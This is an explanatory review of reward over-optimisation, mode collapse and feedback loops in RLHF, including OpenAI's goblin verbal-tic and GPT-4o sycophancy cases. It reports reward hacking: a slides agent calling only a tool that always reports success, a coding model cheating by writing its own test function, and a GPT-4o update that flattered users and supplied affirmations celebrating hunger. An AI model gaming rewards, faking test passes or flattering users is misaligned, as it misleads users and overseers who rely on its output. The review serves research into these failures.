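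Training can reinforce a high-scoring feature only if it appears in the policy's samples. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in an AI judge to see whether a policy would exploit them. The policy exploited biases towards certain words and towards self-praise on both datasets tested. In two other settings it did not exploit the planted bias, and the paper suggests that this was because it rarely produced the favoured behaviour.

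### Narrowing and exploitation

Papers often discuss over-optimisation and mode collapse together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) discusses narrow, repetitive patterns as part of over-optimisation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists the two as separate failures, and attributes over-optimisation to errors in the learned reward and mode collapse to weak regularisation. Keeping them separate is more useful, because either can happen without the other.

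Output can narrow while quality improves. In the three-answer example, moving to β = 0.1 raised the good answer's share from 49% to 78% and also raised average quality. Huang and colleagues noticed that answers to the same prompt became more alike late in training, although the trained models still had higher win rates than their starting models. Ordinary quality checks can miss this narrowing. As *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, every answer from a collapsed policy may score well, so the loss of variety shows only when someone compares many answers.

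A policy can also exploit a score without settling on one answer. How much the output narrows depends on how much of the text the rewarded feature determines. Rewarding length leaves the content almost entirely free, rewarding an apology determines about a sentence, and rewarding space adventures determines the subject of the whole story. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose answers became wordier and noncommittal, with more citations and jargon. Those habits could appear in thousands of quite different answers.

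*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also contains limited evidence that exploitative answers need not be unusually alike. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers sorted a model's answers by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. The model's internal representations of the answers had an average similarity of 0.67 among the exploitative answers and 0.75 among the normal ones. If anything, the exploitative answers were slightly more varied, though similar representations don't always mean similar text.

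The form over-optimisation takes can depend on the scorer. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) compares policies trained with GRPO on rewards from two models that score mathematical solutions step by step. With Qwen's scorer, which mainly penalised mistakes, the policy collapsed to a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contained no mathematics, and so no mistakes to penalise. With Skywork's scorer, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, and 43% of its gain in reward came from style.

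An agent trained to make slides shows both failures at once. One of its tools reviewed the slides without changing them and always reported success, which earned the agent a small bonus. *Learning to Present* (2026) reports that the agent, trained without a KL penalty, ended up calling only that tool while its reward climbed from −1 towards 0.

None of these studies measures how often the two failures coincide. The published cases are a biased sample, because a word that appears in every story is much easier to notice than an exploit that takes many forms, so they may make the overlap look more common than it is. Baldo and colleagues come closest to measuring it. In one counselling run, an AI model looked for repeated patterns that seemed to earn high scores and added penalties for them as they emerged, 20 in all. In the ordinary run, which had no penalties, the average number of these patterns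 per reply almost tripled during training. About half of the fall in the counselling benchmark score came from one of its five parts, which marks replies down for repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Scores on the other four parts also fell, by smaller amounts, so repetition was not the only problem.

The final counselling score was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them, which suggests that the repeated patterns and the loss of quality were closely linked in this task. When the reward model was instead retrained on examples of the patterns, the policy over-optimised again and produced mostly different patterns.

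A reliable estimate would need measurements of both variety and independently judged quality throughout many training runs, including successful ones. The scaling experiments on best-of-n, reinforcement learning and DPO measured quality at many distances from the starting policy, but not how varied the answers were.

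## Retraining reward models on the tuned model's own output

A reward model's errors grow as training moves the policy towards text unlike the reward model's training data. The obvious remedy is to collect new ratings on that text and retrain the reward model. This is called iterated RLHF, and each round consists of sampling new pairs of completions, labelling them, training a new reward model on the labels, and training the policy with that reward model.

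Developers retrain the reward model in the hope that raters will correct whatever error the policy has been exploiting. Suppose the first reward model adds a point to any joke that comes with an apology, and 90% of the policy's jokes now include one. In 18% of the new pairs, one joke has an apology and the other doesn't. Raters mostly pick the joke without the apology, so the second reward model learns not to reward apologies.

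If the policy apologises every time, though, no pair contains a joke without an apology, so the new labels can't correct the bonus for apologising. The data also covers less and less of what the policy could have written. Once the mugging pun makes up 95% of its coffee jokes, about 90% of the pairs compare the pun with itself, and only two or three pairs in 1,000 compare two other jokes. Errors about rare completions may therefore survive every round, and the policy could exploit them later.

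### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues tested the loop with a gold model in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they collected labels on 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

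Over-optimisation shrank and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the SFT model kept positive gold scores at the same divergences. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained in every configuration.

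Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. The older labels cover text that the current policy no longer writes, but pooling also provides more data, and the other configurations help separate these two effects. Reward models trained on only the newest labels did much better than the first-round model, although they had no more data, so fresh labels help. A sample of the same size from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest labels, so most of the extra gain from pooling seems to come from quantity. Averaging the reward models from different rounds added little at 70 million parameters but came close to pooling at 160 million.

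Restarting from the SFT model was the safest choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, over-optimised policies did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarted policies whose reward models used the same sampling scheme kept improving. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues blame a loss of entropy during prolonged training. That would fit the update rule, since a reward can reinforce only what the policy still samples.

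### How a policy shapes its next reward model

Changing the policy changes the data used to train the next reward model, so it also changes the scores the policy will get later. Ordinary RLHF treats the current reward model as fixed. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) derived the training objective that would account for this effect. Under that objective, each completion's reward would combine its current score with the change in the policy's average score from giving that completion slightly more weight in the reward model's training.

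For an overrated completion, the second part is usually negative, because new labels pull its score down. Their method, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), approximates this part by looking only at the completion's own score. In the simplest case,

corrected score = r − c(r − U)

where r is the current score, U is the true quality, and c combines the strength of the correction with how easily training changes that score. Suppose a dud joke scores 1.5 but is worth 0.5, while the pun scores 1.2 and is worth 1.2. Ordinary training favours the dud. With c at 0.5, the dud's corrected score is 1.0 and the pun keeps its 1.2.

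Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of ordinary training "alignment collapse". The policy exploits one error, and by the time retraining has corrected it, the policy has moved to another region where the scores are wrong. They argue that a policy that anticipated retraining would correct itself. That isn't obvious for the full version of their term, which favours anything that raises future scores, including completions that would make the next reward model score too highly. The approximation is safer because it pulls every score towards the true quality.

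In their main toy experiment, which involves no language, the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space where true quality peaks at one spot. The reward model, a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, learns to predict quality from the 50 most recent samples. The policy and reward model take turns training 4,000 times. Under ordinary training, the policy first approached the peak and then drifted away from it. With FPO it reached the peak, but the correction used the true quality directly, while the ordinary policy received that information only through the reward model.

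Collapse in this setting depended heavily on the reward model's capacity. Ordinary training largely avoided collapse when the reward model had 256 units per layer instead of 32. Keeping every past sample also let the ordinary policy approach the peak, but extending the memory from one sample to 500 did not reliably help.

The language test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short completions to a prompt and trained on the one with the best score. Another model, the oracle, then labeled a comparison between that completion and a reference completion, and the reward model trained on the labeled comparison. Afterwards, Qwen3.5-9B compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

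| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle labels against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| FPO without oracle labels against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| FPO with oracle labels against FPO without | 446 | 232 | 139 |

FPO chose among the eight completions without oracle labels, but the reward model still trained on oracle labels. To choose, FPO estimated the reward model's error from how much that model's scores had changed in the latest update. The estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

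This second version is the fairer test of foresight, and its advantage is small. The one-sided p-value is 0.029, a two-sided test would give about 0.06, and each method had only one training run. The oracle version had a larger advantage, but it used the labels to choose what to train on.

The oracle is a frozen copy of the same Llama model, and it scores each completion by how probable its tokens are, on average, under that model. This is a strange measure of quality because it equates "true quality" with predictability, which is what typicality bias favours. The oracle version may have given more truthful answers partly because it stayed close to the original Llama. The comparisons can't rule this out because they include only the trained models. They also don't establish that ordinary training collapsed, since all three models scored about 49% on a test of general knowledge.

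### Why one loop recovers and the other collapses

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Wolf and colleagues' successful runs, the policy restarted from the SFT model each round, a new reward model was trained on labels for at least 1,000 prompts, and the loop ran only four times. In the toy experiment that collapsed, the policy carried over from round to round, the reward model was too small for the task and retained only 50 samples, and the loop ran thousands of times. Where their conditions overlap, the results agree. In both studies, larger reward models and a full history of labels helped, and carried-over policies failed to recover.

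Neither study measured variety. Wolf and colleagues name falling entropy as a cause but don't report entropy measurements, and the Llama test compares only one answer per question from each model, which can't detect mode collapse.

Better scores wouldn't necessarily restore variety anyway, because optimisation at a small β turns even an accurately learned slight preference into near-certainty.

### Sharpening that adds up over rounds

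The starting point of each round affects narrowing as well as recovery. Suppose developers use the last policy as the new reference policy, and the reward stays the same. The exact solution then multiplies each completion's probability by exp(r/β) in every round, so after T rounds

π_T(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(T · r(x, y)/β)

Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore sharpen a preference as much as one round at β = 0.1, because each round's penalty limits only the distance from the previous round's model. If the reference stays fixed at the SFT model, the optimum is the same in every round and the sharpening doesn't accumulate.

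Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that such loops can collapse under identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. This method scores a completion by its average chance of beating the completions that the policy currently samples. If raters rank the completions consistently, aggressive updates on the policy's own samples can drive the policy towards a single preferred completion.

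Circular preferences can produce oscillation instead. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then C scores best when A is common, because it beats A. Once C is common, B scores best, and once B is common, A does again. Chen and colleagues also found settings that guarantee stability, and they found similar behaviour when they analysed DPO.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave small language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then ran DPO repeatedly, using the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. When each cycle continued from the last model's weights, the trait reliably grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the trait mostly did not grow. This matches Wolf and colleagues' advice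 to restart. However, no one rated the answers, and the experiment assumes that users always prefer the newest model's output.

Unusually, Roe and colleagues also measured variety, using the branching factor, which reflects how widely a model spreads its probability as it writes. The branching factor rose at first as the trait grew, and fell in the runs where the text became badly incoherent. A model can therefore bring luck into every answer while its wording becomes less predictable. Its output would then count as more varied on a measure of wording, though a user who asked for ordinary advice might well not find it so.

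### When AI models supply the labels

*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that AI models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves. The last preference is the most worrying in a reward loop, because a model may give better labels to the kinds of answers it already writes often.

In self-rewarding training, the policy is its own judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a pure form in which a completion's reward is its log-probability under the current model. Putting that reward into the exact solution, with the current model as the reference, gives

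π_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. The table follows four equally good jokes.

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| After 1 round | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| After 2 rounds | 72% | 23% | 5% | 0.3% |
| After 3 rounds | 91% | 9% | 0.4% | 0.001% |

Nobody has expressed a preference between these jokes. A model prompted to grade its own answers doesn't have to follow its own probabilities so closely, so this is an extreme case, and other self-rewarding systems may behave differently.

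Using the same judge for reward and evaluation can also hide a loss of variety. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to solve mathematics problems in more varied ways, with a Qwen model judging the variety and supplying the reward. During training, variety fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to a GPT judge that wasn't used in training. Before training, the GPT judge had rated the solutions as more varied than the Qwen judge had. The policy had apparently learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge counted.

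Few studies track variety from round to round. *DIVE* (2025) does so for a model that repeatedly trains on its own solutions, comparing the plain method with one designed to preserve variety. The modified method scored higher on all six measures in every round, and its lead grew over the rounds. We would expect a growing lead if the plain method loses more variety each round, but the lead could also grow if only the modified method gains variety.

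### When curated outputs become training data

The loop can form without a reward model, or even a developer who intends to tune anything. The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures per request, and they pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and other models can train on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed repeated rounds of this cycle in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that users choose among K outputs according to an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the next model learns to reproduce the chosen outputs exactly.

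When K is very large, each round of curation multiplies an output's probability by exp(r), up to rescaling. By the same arithmetic as before, t rounds are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. Outputs with less than the highest reward eventually disappear, and those that share the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another.

With only two options, the process is slower. Suppose that a share p of coffee jokes are the pun and the rest are one other joke. Users see two jokes at a time and prefer the pun with probability q. The pun's share in the next round is

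p + (2q − 1) · p(1 − p)

The table shows its share when the two jokes start equally common and q is 55%. In the lower rows, part of each round's training data comes from the original source, where both jokes are still equally common.

| Original data in each round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| 50% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

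Even a small steady supply of original data prevents complete collapse, although it doesn't remove the tilt.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator trained on ten classes of picture. When they selected images by a classifier's probability of "airplane", the generator produced almost nothing but airplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, closer to the concerns about comfortable completions, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward favoured no class by design, but the classes still became steadily more unequal, presumably because the classifier recognises some more confidently than others. When two thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

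Selection seems to matter more than reuse alone. Roe and colleagues also had models imitate their predecessors' output with no preference step, restarting from the original model each time. The traits mostly persisted or faded, and in the experiments with free-form documents they grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

This could be compatible with a theoretical result by Ren and colleagues that seems to contradict it. As *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises the result, repeated self-training steadily amplifies models' prior biases if they learn from examples in roughly the way Bayesian statistics prescribes. Roe and colleagues had added their traits artificially, so those traits would fade if the model returned to its original habits, which would be consistent with the theory.

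In *The Alignment Game* (2026), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues model a company that filters a language model's training data and a public that decides which outputs stay in circulation. If both have the same favourites, all other outputs disappear exponentially fast. If their favourites only partly overlap, the shared ones survive. They also prove that, when the favourites differ, no such process can at once preserve what each side alone likes best, give both sides equal influence and produce a result that doesn't depend on the starting data.

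These proofs assume that the original data shrinks to a negligible share, as in the first row of the table above. The accompanying test on GPT-2 used preferences about answer length. When both sides preferred four-word answers, the average length reached four words within ten rounds, but Falahati and colleagues did not measure how varied those answers were.

Users' tastes may also change with exposure. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose preferences drift towards the model's output. When the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes in an image generator's output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when they initially preferred cats, the output moved towards cats.

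Changing the speed of the drift in preferences made little difference to the outcome of this experiment, which began with a strong preference for one class. In principle, drift could still lock in an early favourite that arose by accident. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to equal whichever preference came first. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data leads to a single outcome from any starting point, but at the experiment's settings the proof would require synthetic data to make up less than one ten-billionth of the total, compared with 10% in the experiment.

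## Two documented cases in ChatGPT: goblins and flattery

Most of the loops described so far ran in small models or simulations. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in ChatGPT. In one, its models kept mentioning goblins. In the other, a model flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) covers models released from November 2025 onwards. After GPT-5.1 came out that month, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't look alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no absolute rates.

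Mentions of "goblin" rose more with GPT-5.4, and where they appeared gave a clue to the cause. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) asking for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

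The prompt explains part of this, but not why the habit grew from model to model. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning runs that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. This figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, but at the usual KL penalties, a small advantage would be enough to strengthen the habit.

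The Nerdy reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. We would expect this if training raised the word's logit by about the same amount whatever the prompt. Adding 1.1 to a rare word's logit roughly triples its probability, so a rate of 1% with the Nerdy prompt would become about 3%, and 0.01% without it would become about 0.03%.

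OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers the model generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

The last two steps can carry the habit into a new model. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with those words. OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

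### The fixes, and what they leave untested

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered examples containing them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI resorted to an instruction for Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the company told the model never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction can suppress the words without changing the model's weights.

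OpenAI measured the word counts, the concentration in Nerdy, the difference in scores and the parallel rise during training. The claim that the reward caused the rise is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Answers with a goblin in them were probably more playful in other ways too, so the audit can't show whether the reward favoured the word or the style. OpenAI describes both. It says it gave particularly high rewards to creature metaphors, but in the first step of the loop it describes, training rewards a playful style. Either would make goblins more common, but if the reward favoured the style, another playful tic could replace them once they were removed. Swapping "goblin" for another word and scoring the answer again would help show which one the reward favoured.

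The evidence for the fine-tuning steps is weaker. Goblins appeared in GPT-5.5's data, so the habit could have passed from one model to the next through fine-tuning, but this doesn't show how much of the increase fine-tuning caused. Since GPT-5.5 began training before the investigation ended, the Nerdy reward may also have affected the model directly.

OpenAI reports no experiment that removed one step and left the others in place. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 when Nerdy was retired, but Nerdy had supplied two thirds of them, so the total would have dropped sharply even if the model's habits hadn't changed. The company gives no separate results for removing the reward and filtering the data. A clean test would train the same model once without the reward and once without the reused answers.

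*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an outside attempt to reproduce the habit. In about an hour of testing GPT models, simple one-turn chats produced no goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5 named a gorilla six times and a giraffe four times, and GPT-5.1 named a giraffe seven times and a gorilla three. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's figures, because an answer with a 20% chance of appearing in each reply would be missing from all ten about one time in nine, and naming an animal is a different task from choosing a metaphor.

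### A controlled test of the spread

Later in 2026, the goblins became an experiment. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small models on answers that included the word "Goblin", using the same system prompt throughout, and then counted the word under other prompts. These are the rates when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant":

| Model and method | Training prompt | Other prompts |
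|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with an added KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with an added KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The added penalty discourages the model from departing from its original answers when there is no special system prompt. With the penalty, the model mentioned goblins mostly under the special prompt used in training.

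Without the penalty, the spread depended on the training prompt. The researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal representations from those under its default prompt. Across 15 prompts and four habits, habits stayed more confined to the training prompt when this distance was larger, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. After training with a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. This fits poorly with OpenAI's explanation, because Nerdy was also a playful mentor and its goblin habit spread beyond that personality.

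Training history might reconcile the two. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt, later goblin training under other prompts no longer stayed confined to those prompts, and the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of this drop is trivial, since the model already said "goblin" everywhere. But the same initial training also made sycophancy, a quite different habit, spread more widely, and its gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, so a habit learned under Nerdy may have spread beyond it more easily.

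The goblin experiments trained models by imitation. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a Qwen model trained under a programmer prompt learned to cheat on coding tasks by writing its own test function. It cheated on 50% of tasks under that prompt and on 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating. So a habit rewarded under one prompt can spread well beyond it, at least when the reward is as large as it was here. Adding the penalty reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but it removed most of the accuracy gain.

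### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, a year before the goblin account, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and praised them whether or not they deserved it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a case reported by Bloomberg and retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it supplied them. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

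OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. According to its follow-up of 2 May, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

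As an invented example of how that could happen, suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward scores them 0.2 and 0.8. The two answers start out equally likely, and β is 0.1.

| Weight on thumbs reward | Frank answer's score | Flattering answer's score | Flattering share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 5% |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 27% |
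| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 73% |

Only the balance between the two rewards changes in this example. Several small adjustments could shift that balance without any one looking dangerous.

It isn't entirely clear how new the thumbs data was. OpenAI described such feedback as a normal part of training in its first post, but said in the follow-up that the update introduced an additional reward signal based on it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, took this to be the first reward of its kind at the company and thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

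OpenAI's tests missed the problem for two reasons. None of the evaluations required before launch tracked sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied on much the same judgments as the new reward. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model does well on both. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

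OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose from several default personalities, which later included Nerdy.

This explanation of the cause is tentative. OpenAI calls it an early assessment, and says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift. The company did not publish rates of sycophancy from before and after the update, or a version trained without the thumbs reward. Restoring the old model reversed every change at once, so it doesn't show the effect of any single change.

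Other studies provide better evidence that people reward agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's stated view often get higher preference ratings, and that optimising for those ratings can make answers less truthful. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. The participants still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

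### When RLHF amplifies agreement

A preference for agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that tuning will increase it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. From the exact solution of the RLHF objective it follows that

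odds of agreeing after tuning = odds before × M(agree)/M(correct)

where M is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers of each kind. (The paper's own β is the inverse of the one used here.) Agreement increases exactly when M is larger for the agreeing answers.

When optimisation is weak, only average rewards matter, so agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse the effect. Suppose half of the answers agree with the user and score 1. The other half are corrections, of which one in ten is excellent and scores 2 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.2. At β = 1, agreement rises from 50% to 62%. At β = 0.1, where optimisation is stronger, it falls to about 0.05% because the few excellent corrections outweigh all the other answers. A few very high-scoring flattering answers could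 instead increase agreement.

If a model almost never endorses the false belief at the start, there is little for training to amplify. Shapira and colleagues say that this effectively removes the effect, but whether it does also depends on β. If the ratio of the two averages is 100, training raises agreement from 1% to 50%.

The gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from comparisons that pair one with the other. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters exactly, the gap equals the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the formula fits badly, the raters' preference for agreement has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

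Agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons with corrections and still get a lower average score from the reward model. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the reward model scores them slightly lower on average.

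Raters may favour agreement because an agreeing answer can seem more supportive, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Thumbs ratings work this way, since the user who expressed the belief decides whether to press the button.

To see how common the tilt is, they used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. But the model wrote the two sets under different instructions, one of which told it to support the user, so some of the gap may reflect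 tone or length.

Next they used a reward model to pick the best of N answers from another model. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The same reward model had sorted the prompts, so this mainly shows that its bias on a prompt carries over from one model's answers to another's. A model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from, but they compared only one such pair. The reward models they tested favoured correction on most prompts, so the number of prompts where the reward favoured agreement wouldn't by itself predict this increase.

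Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty of β · log(M(agree)/M(correct)) from the reward of agreeing answers whenever this value is positive. In the example at β = 1, the penalty is 0.51 and agreement stays at 50%. The resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum among those that don't raise agreement above its starting level. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, which the policy might learn to evade, and Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with it. A cruder penalty in earlier work reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

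### A word and a stance

The goblin case documents more of a reward loop than the GPT-4o case does.

| Link | Goblins | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours the pattern | Measured in an audit of rewards | Inferred from the use of thumbs data |
| Training makes it more common | Tracked during training | Noticed after launch, no rates published |
| Output returns as training data | Found in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | Not reported |
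| A later model shows more of it | Yes, but the cause isn't isolated | OpenAI restored the older model |

Shapira and colleagues' mechanism works in a single round of tuning with a fixed reward, so it can explain GPT-4o's flattery without any data fed back from the model's earlier answers. If the update had stayed in use, people's ratings of its flattering answers could have become training data for the next round, but it lasted only a few days.

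Much of the difference in evidence arises because goblins are easier to detect than sycophancy. A program can count goblins in millions of answers. To recognise sycophancy, someone has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted, as Wu and colleagues point out. Even a word count needs some judgment, so OpenAI had to check whether the frogs belonged. Developers now try to measure sycophancy too. Anthropic's automated audit, with about 4,000 investigations per model, gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 1.77 for Opus 5.

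The remedies differ for the same reason. OpenAI could filter creature words out of its data and lose little, but filtering out agreement would also remove answers to users who were right. Users complained that the model was too familiar, and employees reported the goblins, but the people in the A/B test liked the flattering model, so more feedback like theirs would not have corrected the flattery.

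Neither account reports how varied the answers were. A measure of variety could easily miss flattery, because a sycophantic model gives opposite answers to two users with opposite beliefs, even though it is agreeing with both.

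## How much output narrows, and at which stage

In 2022, users of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 noticed that its answers varied little. When asked for a random number up to 100, it often gave 97, while the answers from OpenAI's untuned models were spread fairly evenly. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that labellers had given the highest rating. It had not used RLHF, although a widely read post attributed the lack of variety to RLHF and other people repeated that explanation for months.

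*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compares this model with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model didn't favour 97. Across four prompts that asked for a random number, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. The 2022 post had also described a story whose narrator kept leaving after a few lines. When Conjecture gave the story to an older untuned model, the narrator left in six of ten completions.

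This is weak evidence that tuning doesn't reduce variety. Two of the four prompts imitated a computer printing a random number, which all the models handled well. The story test used a temperature of 0.3, which would narrow any model's output. One commenter objected that next-token entropy can miss the kind of sameness that users notice, such as stories that all end at a wedding. The commenter also found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer toward different kinds of poems than text-davinci-002.

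Researchers need to compare whole answers from the same model before and after each training stage to find out which stage narrows its output. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) did this for a series of models and found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward-based tuning affect variety in next-token predictions differently from variety in finished outputs.

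Later papers usually cite an early controlled study by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023). According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the study found that RLHF reduced the variety of summaries both within and across prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning, but it found no meaningful difference for general instructions.

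### Thirteen checkpoints of one model

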